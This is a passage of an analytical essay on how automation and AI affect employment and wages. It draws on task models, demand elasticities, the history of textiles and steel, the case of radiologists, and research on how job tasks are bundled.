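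Studies of single firms can look much more encouraging. French manufacturers that adopted robots increased their employment by 10 percent, but they grew partly by taking business from competitors, who then needed fewer people. Restrepo warns that we can learn little about total employment from such results. The same caution applies to reports that companies using AI are hiring.

### Why small savings are bad for workers

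Software that does a task for 95 percent of what a worker costs displaces that worker just as completely as software that does it for 5 percent. But the more expensive software saves very little money, so it has almost no productivity effect to offset the displacement. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such inventions "so-so" technologies.

The cost saving needed to keep wages from falling depends on whether firms can get more capital. Suppose first that the amount of capital is fixed, workers initially receive 60 percent of income, and machines take over tasks that make up 1 percent of all spending. Displacement alone lowers wages by about 1.7 percent (0.01/0.60). If the machines are 10 percent cheaper than the workers, output rises by only about 0.1 percent, so wages still fall by about 1.6 percent.

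The percentage gain in output is roughly the weight of the automated tasks times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the old cost to the new cost. Wages break even when that logarithm equals 1/0.60, meaning the machine costs about a fifth as much as the workers. Even the ATM would have narrowly missed that threshold, since by the figures Oks cites, an ATM transaction cost about a quarter as much as one with a human teller.

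Capital is fixed only for a short time, because firms can build more machines. Restrepo shows that automation cannot lower the average wage if markets are competitive and firms can get as much capital as they want at a constant price. Even when the new machines are barely cheaper than workers, firms keep investing until output per worker has risen enough to offset the smaller labour share. This corresponds to the row in the table where output rises 20 percent. Income from capital is then $60,000 per worker instead of $40,000, so at an unchanged rate of return the economy needs 50 percent more capital per worker. Wages can fall while firms are still building that capital.

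Some workers can lose even when the average wage doesn't fall. Suppose clerks receive 30 percent of national income, all other workers receive another 30 percent, and automating clerical tasks saves 0.3 percent of costs. With capital freely available, workers' total pay has to rise by 0.3 percent of national income. If clerks' pay falls by 5 percent, other workers' pay rises by 6 percent. Average pay rises by only 0.5 percent, and the main effect is to move income from clerks to other workers.

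According to Restrepo, a group of workers sees its real wage fall only if its members cannot easily move to other tasks and the savings from automation are small. If they could move easily, they would share the loss with everyone who competes for the same work, and the overall savings would leave all of them slightly better off. If the savings were large, demand for the group's remaining tasks would rise enough to make up for the ones it lost.

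American experience since 1980 looks much more like the clerks' example than like a general gain. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation raised overall wages by 6 percent. But for groups of workers that lost 10 percent more of their tasks to automation, pay fell by about 15 percent relative to others. Differences in task losses account for about half of the change in relative wages between groups from 1980 to 2016.

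### The three stories in these terms

The teller story relies on a productivity effect within one industry, since ATMs made branches cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. In the bookkeeper story, cheaper arithmetic raised demand for the tasks that accountants still did, and there was also a reinstatement effect if "what if" analysis counts as a new task. The farm story relies on a productivity effect across the whole economy, because families spent what they saved on food on other things that people made.

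Restrepo argues that the price elasticity of demand, which is central to the teller story, mainly determines which firms and industries gain or lose workers. A large rise in demand when prices fall can keep people in an occupation, but it has no clear effect on wages and employment across the economy.

### Can wages rise while the labour share falls?

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that a falling labour share is more likely to raise wages than to lower them. They show that for any given amount of capital per worker, there is a labour share at which the average wage is highest. Automation raises the average wage while the labour share is above that level, because output grows by more than enough to make up for workers' smaller share. Once the share is below that level, further automation lowers the average wage.

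Autor and Kausik estimate that the labour share is still above this point in all twelve rich countries they studied. Their data cover the United States from 1954 to 2019, and Japan and ten European countries from 1995 to 2020 or 2021. For the United States, they estimate that a 1 percent fall in the labour share raises the average wage by 2.4 percent. The American labour share fell by about 0.1 percent a year. By this estimate, that fall accounts for 16 percent of real wage growth over the period. Growth in general productivity and in capital per worker accounts for most of the rest.

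In the other eleven countries, the labour share rose slightly on average, and Autor and Kausik estimate that this reduced wage growth by about 6 percent. The evidence that wages have risen because the labour share fell therefore comes mainly from one country.

Unsurprisingly, US wages did not fall even though the labour share did. Autor and Kausik cite BLS figures in which that share fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019. To keep wages from falling, output per worker had to grow by only 16 percent over those 32 years, or less than half a percent a year, which could easily have happened for reasons unrelated to automation.

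The estimate assumes a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both workers and capital doubles output. It also assumes that new technology or more capital caused the labour share to fall. Autor and Kausik agree that if the share fell instead because firms gained the power to charge higher prices, wages would fall with no gain in output to compensate.

A more serious problem is that the result depends on the units in which they measure capital. In their equation, the gain from shifting work to capital depends on the logarithm of capital per hour of labour. Their American estimate implies very roughly $200 of capital per hour, and the logarithm of 200 is about 5.3. If they had measured capital in thousands of dollars, the same amount would be 0.2, whose logarithm is negative. With everything else in the equation unchanged, a falling labour share would then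 lower wages.

Autor and Kausik's 16 percent figure deserves little weight because it depends on the units used, and a real effect can't depend on whether somebody counts in dollars or in thousands of dollars. They hold general productivity constant while tasks move from people to machines, but what counts as constant changes with the units. The task model avoids this problem by calculating the gain from the money saved on each task. Autor and Kausik are still right that wages can rise while the labour share falls.

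### What the basic model leaves out

In the basic model, displaced workers immediately find other tasks by accepting a lower wage, so weaker demand for labour reduces pay but causes no unemployment. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that most models compare the economy before and after a change and skip the period in between, when people are out of work, have the wrong skills or meet employers who do not adjust wages. Many displaced telephone operators went through such a period.

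Adjusting to automation can be slow and costly for workers. Restrepo reports that Americans who held routine jobs in 1980 lost 17 percent of their income relative to other workers over the next two decades. In the Netherlands, workers whose employer invested heavily in automation lost the equivalent of about 10 percent of one year's income over the following five years. The Dutch loss is probably smaller partly because those workers could do the same job at another firm, while demand for routine work fell across the whole American economy.

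The basic model also assumes that employers pay workers no more than they could earn elsewhere. Some jobs do pay more, and Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) argue that firms tend to automate those jobs first. Suppose a worker earns $35 an hour in such a job and could earn $25 elsewhere, and a machine can do the work for $30. The firm saves $5 an hour by automating, and the worker loses $10. The economy loses $5, because it spends $30 on a machine to free a worker whose time is worth $25 in another job. Automation of this kind can therefore lower average wages even when capital is plentiful.

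Finally, the model divides income between labour and capital without specifying who owns the capital. In the row of the table where output rises 10 percent, the average wage falls by $5,000 and income from capital rises by $15,000 per worker. A worker who owned an average share of the country's capital would be $10,000 better off, while one who owned none would be $5,000 worse off. Autor and Kausik mention Norway, which invests its oil profits in a public fund, as a country where most citizens plausibly benefit from capital income.

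## When does cheaper output create more jobs?

Labour-saving machines add jobs in an industry only if customers spend more in total on what it makes. Bessen derived this rule for a single industry and tested it on up to two centuries of American data. The rule explains the rise and fall of factory weaving well, but it doesn't apply to an economy where every industry automates at once.

### The rule for one industry

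Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, starts with an industry that is a small part of the economy and whose only cost is labour. If each worker earns a wage w and produces A units, competition pushes the price down to the labour cost of one unit:

p = w/A

At that price customers buy D(p) units, so the industry needs this many workers:

L = D(p)/A

Now suppose productivity, A, rises by 1 percent. Each unit takes 1 percent less labour and costs 1 percent less. If the price elasticity of demand is ε, customers buy ε percent more, so employment changes by

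ε − 1 percent

With an elasticity of 2, employment grows by 1 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, it shrinks by half a percent.

Labour is the only cost here, so all sales revenue goes to workers, and the number of jobs equals revenue divided by the wage. When the elasticity of demand is above one, a price cut raises revenue, so the industry gains jobs by taking a larger share of its customers' budgets.

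Faster productivity growth makes employment change faster, but it doesn't determine whether employment rises or falls. Bessen points out that productivity in American textiles and steel grew at similar rates when the industries were adding jobs and when they were losing them.

Real industries also pay for machines and materials. The rule still works as long as labour's share of the price stays about the same, so that the price and the labour in each unit fall in about the same proportion.

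### Cotton, steel and cars

*Automation and Jobs* (Bessen, 2017) uses long records of output, trade, employment and working hours in three American industries. It measures output in yards of cloth, tons of raw steel, and numbers of cars and trucks, then estimates how purchases per person responded as output per hour rose. Bessen used output per hour as a proxy for price relative to wages, partly because he had no usable price series for cars.

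| Industry | Productivity growth per year | Early elasticity | Late elasticity | Production workers, 1950 | Production workers, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton textiles* | 2.9% | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) | 350,000 | 16,000 |
| Steel | 2.4% | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) | 550,000 | 100,000 |
| Cars and trucks | 1.4% | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) | | |

*Includes synthetic cloth from 1930.*

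A 1 percent rise in productivity would have added about 1.1 percent to textile jobs in 1810 but removed almost 1 percent in 1995. During the nineteenth century, output per hour in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but cloth consumption rose a hundredfold, so the hours needed to make the cloth more than tripled.

Cheaper cloth was not the only reason. The elasticities describe purchases per person, and a growing population adds customers whatever the price. Ignoring trade and changes in working hours,

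employment growth ≈ (ε − 1) × productivity growth + population growth

Bessen's early and late figures for cotton, together with the type of demand curve he fitted, imply that the elasticity fell below one around the 1870s. Yet textile employment kept growing for decades. With an elasticity of 0.7 and productivity rising 3 percent a year, jobs would have shrunk by 0.9 percent a year without population growth, but the population was growing by about 2 percent a year. Later in the boom, then, population growth more than offset the job losses from automation.

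The rise and fall in jobs is well documented, but the exact elasticities are less certain. Bessen's curves fit the consumption data closely. But when he replaced productivity with the calendar year in a simpler version of the test, the predictions were nearly the same for textiles and steel. He takes this as a sign that his predictions are sound. It also means the data can't easily separate the effect of falling prices from the effect of anything else that changed steadily, such as rising incomes or better transport. The historian Robert Zevin, whose work Bessen discusses in *Technology and Jobs in the Long Run*, thought the settlement of the West was the main reason for the early boom in cloth. But Zevin's own guess at the early elasticity was about 2.5, close to Bessen's.

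### Why demand becomes less elastic

In the early nineteenth century, the average American adult had one set of clothes. When cloth became cheaper, people bought a second set, and later curtains and upholstery. By the middle of the twentieth century, most people had plenty of clothes and bought little more cloth when the price fell again.

Bessen models this by ranking the possible uses of a product by how much they are worth to the buyer. People buy the product for every use that is worth more than the price. Suppose a village has 1,000 possible uses for a bolt of cloth. When the price falls from $8 a bolt to $4, purchases rise from 10 bolts to 60, and total spending rises from $80 to $240. Much later, the price halves again, from 50 cents to 25 cents, but purchases rise only from 950 bolts to 980. Total spending falls from $475 to $245, and by the rule for one industry, employment falls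 too.

Bessen proves that demand follows this pattern for several common distributions of value, including the bell curve. The pattern isn't inevitable, because new uses can appear. It also wouldn't hold if uses followed a power law, with ever more of them at ever lower values, because the elasticity would then stay the same however cheap the product became. But an industry's demand may not stay elastic, and the turning point comes sooner if automation is faster.

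### The factory weavers

An American weaver in 1802 worked one handloom. By 1902, a weaver ran seven or eight power looms and produced more than 25 times as much similar cloth per hour, according to Bessen's *More Machines or Better Machines?* (2008). That is about 96 percent less labour per yard, slightly less than the 98 percent he cites in *Toil and Technology*. Sales would have to grow about 25-fold to make up for a 96 percent saving in labour, half the 50-fold growth needed for a 98 percent saving.

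The first power looms raised and lowered the threads, threw the shuttle and wound up the finished cloth. Weavers still had to replace empty bobbins, mend broken yarn and free stuck shuttles, and a loom stood idle until they did. A beginner might keep one running only 20 percent of the time. Bessen found that much of the labour saving came from what weavers learned on the job rather than from the inventions. The machines made each weaver more productive, but a mill still needed weavers' time to produce more cloth.

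After the power loom reached American mills in 1814, demand for cloth grew by as much as 8 or 9 percent a year, far faster than productivity did. New towns such as Lowell formed around the mills.

American cloth mills lost 95 percent of their production workers between 1950 and 2011. Bessen attributes 71 percent of the loss to productivity growing faster than demand. After 1995, that explains only about a third of the loss, and foreign competition explains most of the rest. The United States still imported relatively little cloth, but imported clothing put the American clothing makers who had bought the mills' cloth out of business.

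By May 2023, the United States had only 15,980 knitting and weaving machine operators, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023*. The bureau's *Textile Mills* puts the median pay of those working in textile mills at $39,430 in 2025, or 77 percent of the median for all occupations. Output per hour in the mills rose 4.8 percent that year, but output fell 2.6 percent and hours worked fell 7 percent.

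Bessen's version of the story ends in the late nineteenth century, when weavers were gaining both jobs and pay. It is accurate for that period but leaves out the later losses. The same demand curve explains both the gains and most of those losses.

### When machines replace people

The rule assumes that price and labour per unit fall at the same rate. When a machine takes over tasks completely, labour per unit can fall much faster than the price, because customers still pay for the machine.

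Suppose a legal document costs $100, including $60 for people's time. AI cuts the cost of people's time to $6, but software and other costs rise from $40 to $44. The price halves to $50, while the labour in each document falls by 90 percent. To keep everyone employed, the firm has to sell ten times as many documents.

The required elasticity is the logarithm of the factor by which sales must grow, divided by the logarithm of the factor by which the price falls. Here it is ln 10 / ln 2, or about 3.3. The table shows how quickly the required elasticity grows when the price halves each time.

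| Labour removed from each unit | Growth in sales needed | Elasticity needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.0 |
| 75% | 4 times | 2.0 |
| 90% | 10 times | 3.3 |
| 99% | 100 times | 6.6 |
| 100% | No amount is enough | None |

By Bessen's estimates, the elasticity of demand for cotton was below the required 3.3 even in 1810. For steel it was slightly above 3.3 in 1860, but it declined as steel became cheaper, so it might not have stayed above 3.3 while the price halved. Only cars, in 1910, were well above the threshold.

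Once machines do every task in making a product, higher demand for it creates no jobs making it. Cheap lift rides, for example, create no work for lift operators, however many people take them. Bessen accepts this. Writing in 2018, when AI could do far less office work than it can now, he expected most AI to automate only some of an occupation's tasks, and he limited his analysis to the next 10 or 20 years.

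### When every industry automates at once

A bank that opens branches or a mill that sells more cloth can draw spending away from other businesses, but all businesses together can't, because there are no others to draw it from.

Suppose every price halves, total money income stays the same and people spend all of it. They buy twice as much overall, so the elasticity of demand for the whole economy is exactly one. It can be above one for some products only if it is below one for others, as it was for food.

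A demand elasticity of one is enough to maintain employment if labour per unit falls only as fast as prices. When both halve, an hour's pay buys twice as much, people buy twice as much, and total hours of work stay the same. Productivity growth had roughly this effect in the long run, which is why total employment could hold up even as farming and weaving employed fewer people.

But if every industry is like the legal firm, labour per unit falls by 90 percent, so total hours fall by 80 percent even though purchases double.

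This is a problem for anyone who applies the single-industry rule to one occupation after another. OpenAI's *The AI Jobs Transition Framework*, for example, rates more than 900 occupations by combining demand elasticity with how much of the work AI can do and how necessary a person is. Such ratings may help show which occupations AI will affect first, but they can't be added up to predict total employment, because spending can't shift toward every occupation at the same time. Likewise, the "Jevons employment effect" that Slok expects in professional work could happen in law or accounting, but not in every industry at once unless total income grows too.

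Total income could grow, because whatever the economy produces is income for somebody. If firms built enough machines to make ten times as much, there would be work for everyone again. In Restrepo's model, plentiful capital protects the average wage this way. But if the legal firm's costs were typical of the economy and all costs other than labour went to capital, producing ten times as much would require about 22 times as much capital. Reaching that level would take more than 30 years even if the capital stock grew by 10 percent a year.

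### Who receives the income

In the legal example, workers received $60 of every $100 that customers spent before automation and $12 afterwards. The owners' share rose from $40 to $88. If the remaining work were divided equally at the old hourly wage, each worker would have a fifth of the old hours and a fifth of the old pay. Because prices have halved, that pay would buy two fifths of what the old pay bought.

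The economy would be twice as rich, so workers could still be better off if they owned enough capital or received some of its income through taxes and public spending.

Who receives the income also affects how many jobs there are. An owner who hires a gardener and a piano teacher creates more work than one who spends the same money on computing. If owners save, their savings can pay for new factories or data centres, but this creates few jobs if machines also do most of the building. If they save and nobody borrows the money to invest, total spending falls and purchases less than double.

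### Are health, care and education the answer?

The usual reply is that people have enormous unmet wants, especially for health care, care of the elderly and education. Two hours of individual tutoring a week for 50 million schoolchildren would occupy 2.5 million full-time tutors. Care for the elderly could employ many more. If everything else became cheap, families and governments could spend the savings on these services, as families once spent the money they saved on food on other things.

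Some evidence suggests that services have more room to grow than manufacturing. Bessen found that between 1984 and 2007, computer use was associated with job growth about 1 percent a year faster in industries outside manufacturing and about 3 percent a year slower within it. But when he controlled for lasting differences between industries, more computer use was associated with slower job growth in both groups, especially in manufacturing. He also grouped hospitals and schools with shops and banks, so we can't infer much from his results about care or education in particular.

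If AI removed a tenth of all American jobs outside health care and social assistance, employment in that sector would have to grow by about 60 percent to replace them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that it will grow by about 8 percent in the decade to 2034.

Household budgets set another limit. Suppose people spend $20 of every $100 on care and $80 on everything else, and that human work accounts for all of the $20 and $48 of the $80. AI then transforms everything except care, as in the legal example. To keep total pay at $68, people would have to raise their spending on care from $20 to about $64. The remaining $36 or so would buy 9 percent less of everything else than before, even at half the price. Total pay would therefore hold up only if people wanted care enough to cut back on other things even as those became cheaper.

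AI could make care and teaching cheaper too, and more people would then buy them. But AI would lower the cost largely by doing some of the work, so the labour needed could again fall faster than the price. Bessen also warns that if AI cuts the cost of health services quickly, demand for them could become satiated, as it did for cloth.

A need for care creates a job only if somebody pays for the care. Many of the people with the greatest unmet needs live mainly on wages or depend on someone who does, and they would have less to spend if income moved from workers to owners. The owners could afford more care but may already have as much as they want. In many countries governments and insurers pay for much of health care and schooling, so the number of jobs in these human services would depend heavily on whether governments taxed the owners' gains to fund them.

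## When does the remaining human work become more valuable?

When machines take over some tasks, the tasks left to people become more valuable if they are essential to production and only people can do them. Both conditions have held for most of the past century. The gain is largest just before machines can do the last of these tasks, and it disappears once they can.

### A limiting case

When tasks are complementary, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) below one, every task is essential, and a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of another. A restaurant with unlimited cooked food and two waiters can serve only as many tables as the two waiters can manage.

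The arithmetic is simplest when σ is 0.5. Suppose production consists of many equally important tasks, and each worker at first does one unit of every task. Output per worker is then

Y = 1 / (average of 1/X over all tasks)

where X is how much of a task gets done per worker. Now machines supply a fraction β of the tasks without limit. For those tasks 1/X is zero, so they no longer hold anything up. People divide their time over the other 1 − β of the tasks, which raises X for each of them to 1/(1 − β). The average of 1/X is therefore (1 − β) × (1 − β), and

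output per worker = 1/(1 − β)²

One factor of 1/(1 − β) comes from the machines, which end the shortage of the tasks they do. The other comes from people concentrating on fewer tasks, and it disappears if displaced workers can't move to the remaining tasks.

| Fraction of tasks automated (β) | Output per worker if people move | Output per worker if they can't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
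| 0.9 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 10,000 | 100 |

The formula no longer applies at β = 1, because no task needs people. Wages then depend on what it costs to have a machine do the same work.

Workers receive all the income in this example because machine services are unlimited and free. If workers can move to the remaining tasks, average pay rises as fast as output. If they can't, at β = 0.9 the tenth of workers whose tasks remain earn 100 times as much as before, and the other nine tenths earn nothing. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the economy, assumes by default that workers move without friction, but it also allows for the case where they can't move at all.

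Besides mobility, the example assumes that everyone is equally good at every remaining task, that the list of tasks never changes, and that only human time is scarce. The size of the gain also depends on σ. If σ is 0.3, automating 90 percent of tasks multiplies output per worker by about 27 instead of 100.

### Seventy years of weak links

Some evidence suggests that σ is below one. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) notes that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. The share of American business income that pays for computers and related equipment fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, even though computing power grew enormously. If computing could easily replace other things, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on it as it became cheaper.

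Jones and Tonetti use a task model with σ at 0.3 to estimate how much of American growth came from automation. In the model, firms switch a task from people to machines as soon as the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving at the task while people working without them barely improve. In private business since 1950, machines' productivity at their tasks has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's.

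The researchers then imagined that machines had improved just as fast as they did, but that firms could use them only for the tasks already automated in 1950. Total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain, grew by 1.2 percent a year between 1950 and 2023. Freezing automation would have removed 87 percent of that growth, because the two thirds of tasks not yet automated would have held output back even as machines became very good at the other third.

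In their figures, people did about 67 percent of tasks in 1950 and 19 percent in 2023, but labour's share of income fell only from 65 to 58 percent. The average task done by people therefore accounted for about three times as large a share of income in 2023 as in 1950.

All of this depends on knowing how many tasks firms had automated in each decade, which Jones and Tonetti estimated using ChatGPT. They had it list at least 100 essential tasks for each sector and estimate what percentage of each was automated in various years. The instructions for the car industry still mention "the fraction of farms" that had automated a task, presumably left over from the agriculture version. They plan to repeat the exercise many times to get a margin of error, but their March 2026 draft doesn't have one.

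The result is sensitive to that measurement. If automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, machines' lead in productivity growth could be as small as 0.1 points a year instead of 3.6, and the draft gives no figure for the lost growth in that case. The result also depends on σ. The 87 percent becomes 57 percent at σ = 0.1 and 134 percent at σ = 0.5, and the higher figure would mean that productivity fell. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk the two gave in February, puts automation's share of past growth at "around half". That may be the same finding in other units, because the lost growth of 1.0 point a year is half of the usual 2 percent growth in income per person. The draft is good evidence that automation mattered a great deal, but the exact figure of 87 percent deserves little weight.

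### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti also use the model to project growth, letting automation speed up research, which leads to more automation. If machines improve at the historical rate for all private business, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be without the acceleration. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. By May, Jones was showing slides in which growth in the second scenario reached 13 percent by 2040.

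The share of income that workers eventually receive depends heavily on what is assumed about the last few tasks. If 3 percent of tasks stay with people forever, machine services become so abundant that workers eventually receive all the income, although growth slows to the rate at which people improve. If machines can do everything, owners of capital eventually receive all of it. In the slower future, average income is almost the same in both cases for about 75 years, so it would be hard to tell from economic growth which one was coming.

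Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post responding to a talk by Jones, objects that σ stops mattering for labour once the weak links are no longer human. Bayesian Investor expects robots that can do general human labour by about 2030, and growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, limited by constraints such as energy. Those dates are guesses, but the point about weak links is right, because a low σ makes whatever is scarce valuable, and that need not be human labour.

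For example, suppose that people who do cognitive work, people who do other work, and the owners of machines, buildings and land each receive a third of all income. AI then does all the cognitive work, in unlimited amounts. The cognitive workers, half the workforce, move to the other work and do it as well as the people already there. With σ at 0.5, output doubles but total pay doesn't change. The owners' income quadruples, because machinery and land are now the scarcest inputs. With σ at 0.3, total pay falls by more than 60 percent. Firms could reverse that fall by building more machines, as in Restrepo's model, but they can't build more land.

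### Inside a single job

In May 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that if AI does 90 percent of a job, everyone will do the other 10 percent. Gans asks in *The Last Ten Per Cent* when that would be true. A lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents might spend the time on strategy, or the firm might need fewer lawyers.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026) model the first possibility in *O-Ring Automation*. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The economist Michael Kremer borrowed it in 1993 to describe production in which one bad step ruins the whole. In the model, a job's output is the quality of all its tasks multiplied together, and the quality of each task rises in proportion to the time a worker spends on it.

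Suppose a worker divides an eight-hour day among four tasks, the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and output is the four qualities multiplied together. Two hours on each task gives an output of 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. If software takes over two tasks at the same quality, the worker can spend four hours on each of the other two, and output rises to 2 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 64. If the software did its two tasks only half as well as the worker had, output would still be 16.

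This job's exposure score, an estimate of how much of its work AI could do, would be one half, but that doesn't necessarily mean half the work will soon disappear. Gans and Goldfarb argue that scores that simply add up tasks overstate displacement when the tasks are complementary, because they leave out what workers do with the time they save.

The size of the gain depends heavily on how much extra time improves the work. If spending twice as long on a task made it only 10 percent better, output in the example would rise from 16 to about 19, and the software would have to be at least 91 percent as good as the worker to avoid making things worse. The firm would gain more by using most of the saved hours to cut its payroll than by spending them on the remaining tasks. Even when each worker becomes much more productive, the number of jobs still depends on how much more customers buy.

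The number of tasks in a job also matters. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, compares a management consultant, who has seven or eight distinct tasks, with a long-haul truck driver, whose job is mostly driving. Suppose automating one task costs $10 million. The firm still has to employ the worker if 19 other tasks remain, but it saves the entire wage bill if none do. Firms therefore have the strongest reason to automate a job's last remaining task, and Imas worries more about truckers and warehouse workers than about consultants, even though consultants have higher AI exposure scores.

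However, automation can reduce a job with twenty tasks to a job with one. A reader commenting on Imas's article pointed out that workers in complex jobs would become more and more valuable, then suddenly lose that value. Pay could suffer even earlier because, as Gans notes, once full automation is credible, the employer has a better alternative to the worker, even while the worker's contribution is growing.

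### Which tasks are left?

Pay also depends on how many people can do the remaining tasks. Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that removing the easy tasks from an occupation raises its pay and makes it harder to enter, while removing the expert tasks has the opposite effects.

The study measured expertise by the language of task descriptions, treating specialised terms as a sign that a task needs special knowledge. According to MIT Sloan, this made it possible to follow more than 300 occupations from 1980 to 2018. Occupations that lost their simpler tasks became more specialised and often better paid, but employment in them declined. Where automation removed the more expert tasks, wages tended to fall as more people took up the work.

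Taxi drivers fit the second pattern. Knowing a city's streets used to set a good driver apart, but navigation software gave that knowledge to anyone with a phone. An accounting clerk whose software does the routine entries is closer to the first pattern. The clerk's remaining work is sorting out exceptions and dealing with clients, which fewer people are qualified to do.

This complicates the reassuring reading of the O-ring model. A worker can have more time for the remaining tasks, do them better, and still earn less because many more people can now do them too. A rise in an occupation's pay also doesn't show that everyone in it gained, since some of the earlier workers may no longer qualify. For AI, much depends on whether it takes over routine tasks such as paperwork or expert ones such as diagnosis.

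### The radiologists

Radiologists are the favourite modern example of workers whom automation made more valuable. Hinton predicted in 2016 that they would be obsolete within five years, according to *AI and the radiologist apocalypse that wasn't* in Faster, Please!. But *Three Ways to Think About AI and Jobs* reports that their number has risen by 17 percent since then, and by 55 percent at the Mayo Clinic, which uses AI extensively.

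Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* puts radiologists' average income at $520,000 in 2025, 48 percent more than in 2015. *Three Ways to Think About AI and Jobs* reports a rise from about $350,000 to $570,000, or 63 percent. Consumer prices rose by about 36 percent over the decade, so the real increase was healthy but much smaller, at roughly 9 percent on the first figure and 20 percent on the second.

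The usual explanation is that a job consists of many tasks. Radiologists spend a minority of their time on diagnosis, according to Works in Progress, so even perfect software for reading scans would replace only part of their job. The article adds that many tools do worse in hospitals than on tests, and that most can diagnose only common abnormalities. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan is less sure of the usual explanation. He knows of no identified task at which radiologists still beat AI, and he suspects that lists of tasks leave out much of what any job involves.

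Ageing patients could explain the growth in numbers even without AI. The American population aged 65 and over grew by roughly a quarter between 2016 and 2024, and older people need more scans. Radiologists became scarcer relative to the patients who need them most. Training one takes more than a decade, so supply responds slowly and a rise in demand pushes up pay. Works in Progress doesn't include ageing among its three explanations.

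The law makes it even harder to generalise from radiology. *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs* (West, 2025) points out that American patients may not legally choose AI in place of a human radiologist. Insurers have also been reluctant to pay for fully autonomous readings. Hospitals therefore could not have replaced radiologists even if the software had been good enough, so the job's survival is weak evidence about the technology. Boles Blogs reports that one hospital chief has asked other executives why they aren't lobbying New York State to allow readings by AI alone, which suggests he doesn't think every scan needs a radiologist.

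Liability gives hospitals another reason to keep a person involved, since somebody has to be held responsible for a missed cancer. Research discussed in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) suggests that jurors' view of who is responsible depends on details such as whether the radiologist looked at the images once or twice.

Nobody has separated the effects of these causes, but they explain different things. Ageing best explains the growing numbers, and slow training best explains the rising pay. The law and the bundle both explain why AI didn't reverse either trend. A state that allowed AI-only readings would be a much better test of how much protection the bundle alone provides.

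### Can AI take the whole bundle?

Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) argue that employers hire people for jobs rather than tasks, so the effect of AI depends on how costly it is to split a job up. When the tasks separate easily (a "weak bundle"), AI takes over some of them, the job narrows, and employment falls if demand doesn't grow enough. When whoever does one task has to do the others (a "strong bundle"), AI helps with the work but the person keeps the job.

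Several things can keep a job's tasks bundled together. Princeton's published notes on a talk by Garicano list the need to coordinate actions, results that an employer can measure only for the whole job, and knowledge gained in one task that helps with another. For example, a radiologist who has read a scan can better advise the surgeon about it, and a hospital would lose that advantage if it gave the two tasks to different workers. Briefly's *AI threatens jobs that can be 'unbundled'* adds legal liability that one person must carry for all the tasks.

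But these are all drawbacks of dividing a job between two workers. They protect a person from software that can do only half the job, but not from general-purpose AI that can do all of it, because then nobody has to divide the job. An AI system that reads the scan could also use what it learned there to advise the surgeon. Once it can do nearly everything, a strong bundle becomes a reason to remove the person, because keeping them means passing cases back and forth, which is inefficient when tasks are strongly bundled.

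In Coy's *May Your Job Be Messy*, Garicano describes an "autonomy threshold" below which AI is an assistant and above which it takes over completely. The threshold is higher for messy work, but AI can still cross it.

There is already some evidence that AI takes over tasks in groups. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, find that AI is more likely to carry out a step if it also does the neighbouring ones, and that jobs use AI less when the steps suited to it are scattered. *Workflows and Automation* concludes from theory that when doing one task makes a worker better at others, automating the first few tasks in a group changes output very little, and automating the rest changes it much more. A long period in which AI barely affects a job is therefore poor evidence that it never will.

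AI can also make the whole bundle of tasks in a job unnecessary, as mobile banking did for tellers when customers stopped coming to the counter. Imas describes "dark warehouses" abroad that run around the clock with very few people. Firms designed them for machines from the start, so there is no human picker's job for the machines to fit into.

*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) shows that a bundle of tasks that survives automation can preserve a senior job while eliminating the job of the less expert worker who used to do the automated task. For example, a law partner who drafts contracts with AI keeps the whole case and no longer needs the junior who wrote the first version.

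Of the reasons to keep a human involved, liability is the one that better AI would weaken least, because a system can be more accurate than any doctor and still have no licence that can be revoked. But legislators could weaken it by making the developer or the hospital liable for the system's mistakes.

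## Can new tasks keep absorbing workers?

New kinds of work employ a large share of Americans, though probably a smaller one than the popular figure of 60 percent. They make up for jobs lost to automation only while people can do the new work better or more cheaply than machines, and general-purpose AI could make that period much shorter.

### New job titles since 1940

Bank of America's claim that 60 percent of today's jobs did not exist in 1940 almost certainly comes from *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024). Census forms ask people to describe their job in their own words, and Census Bureau coders sort the answers using an index of roughly 30,000 job titles. When coders repeatedly see a title that doesn't fit the index, their managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add.

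The researchers compared successive editions of the index up to 2018 and excluded titles that only reworded an old one. New titles included airplane designer in 1950, artificial intelligence specialist in 2000 and wind turbine technician in 2010. Many new titles, such as tattooer in 1950 and drama therapist in 2018, had little to do with technology.

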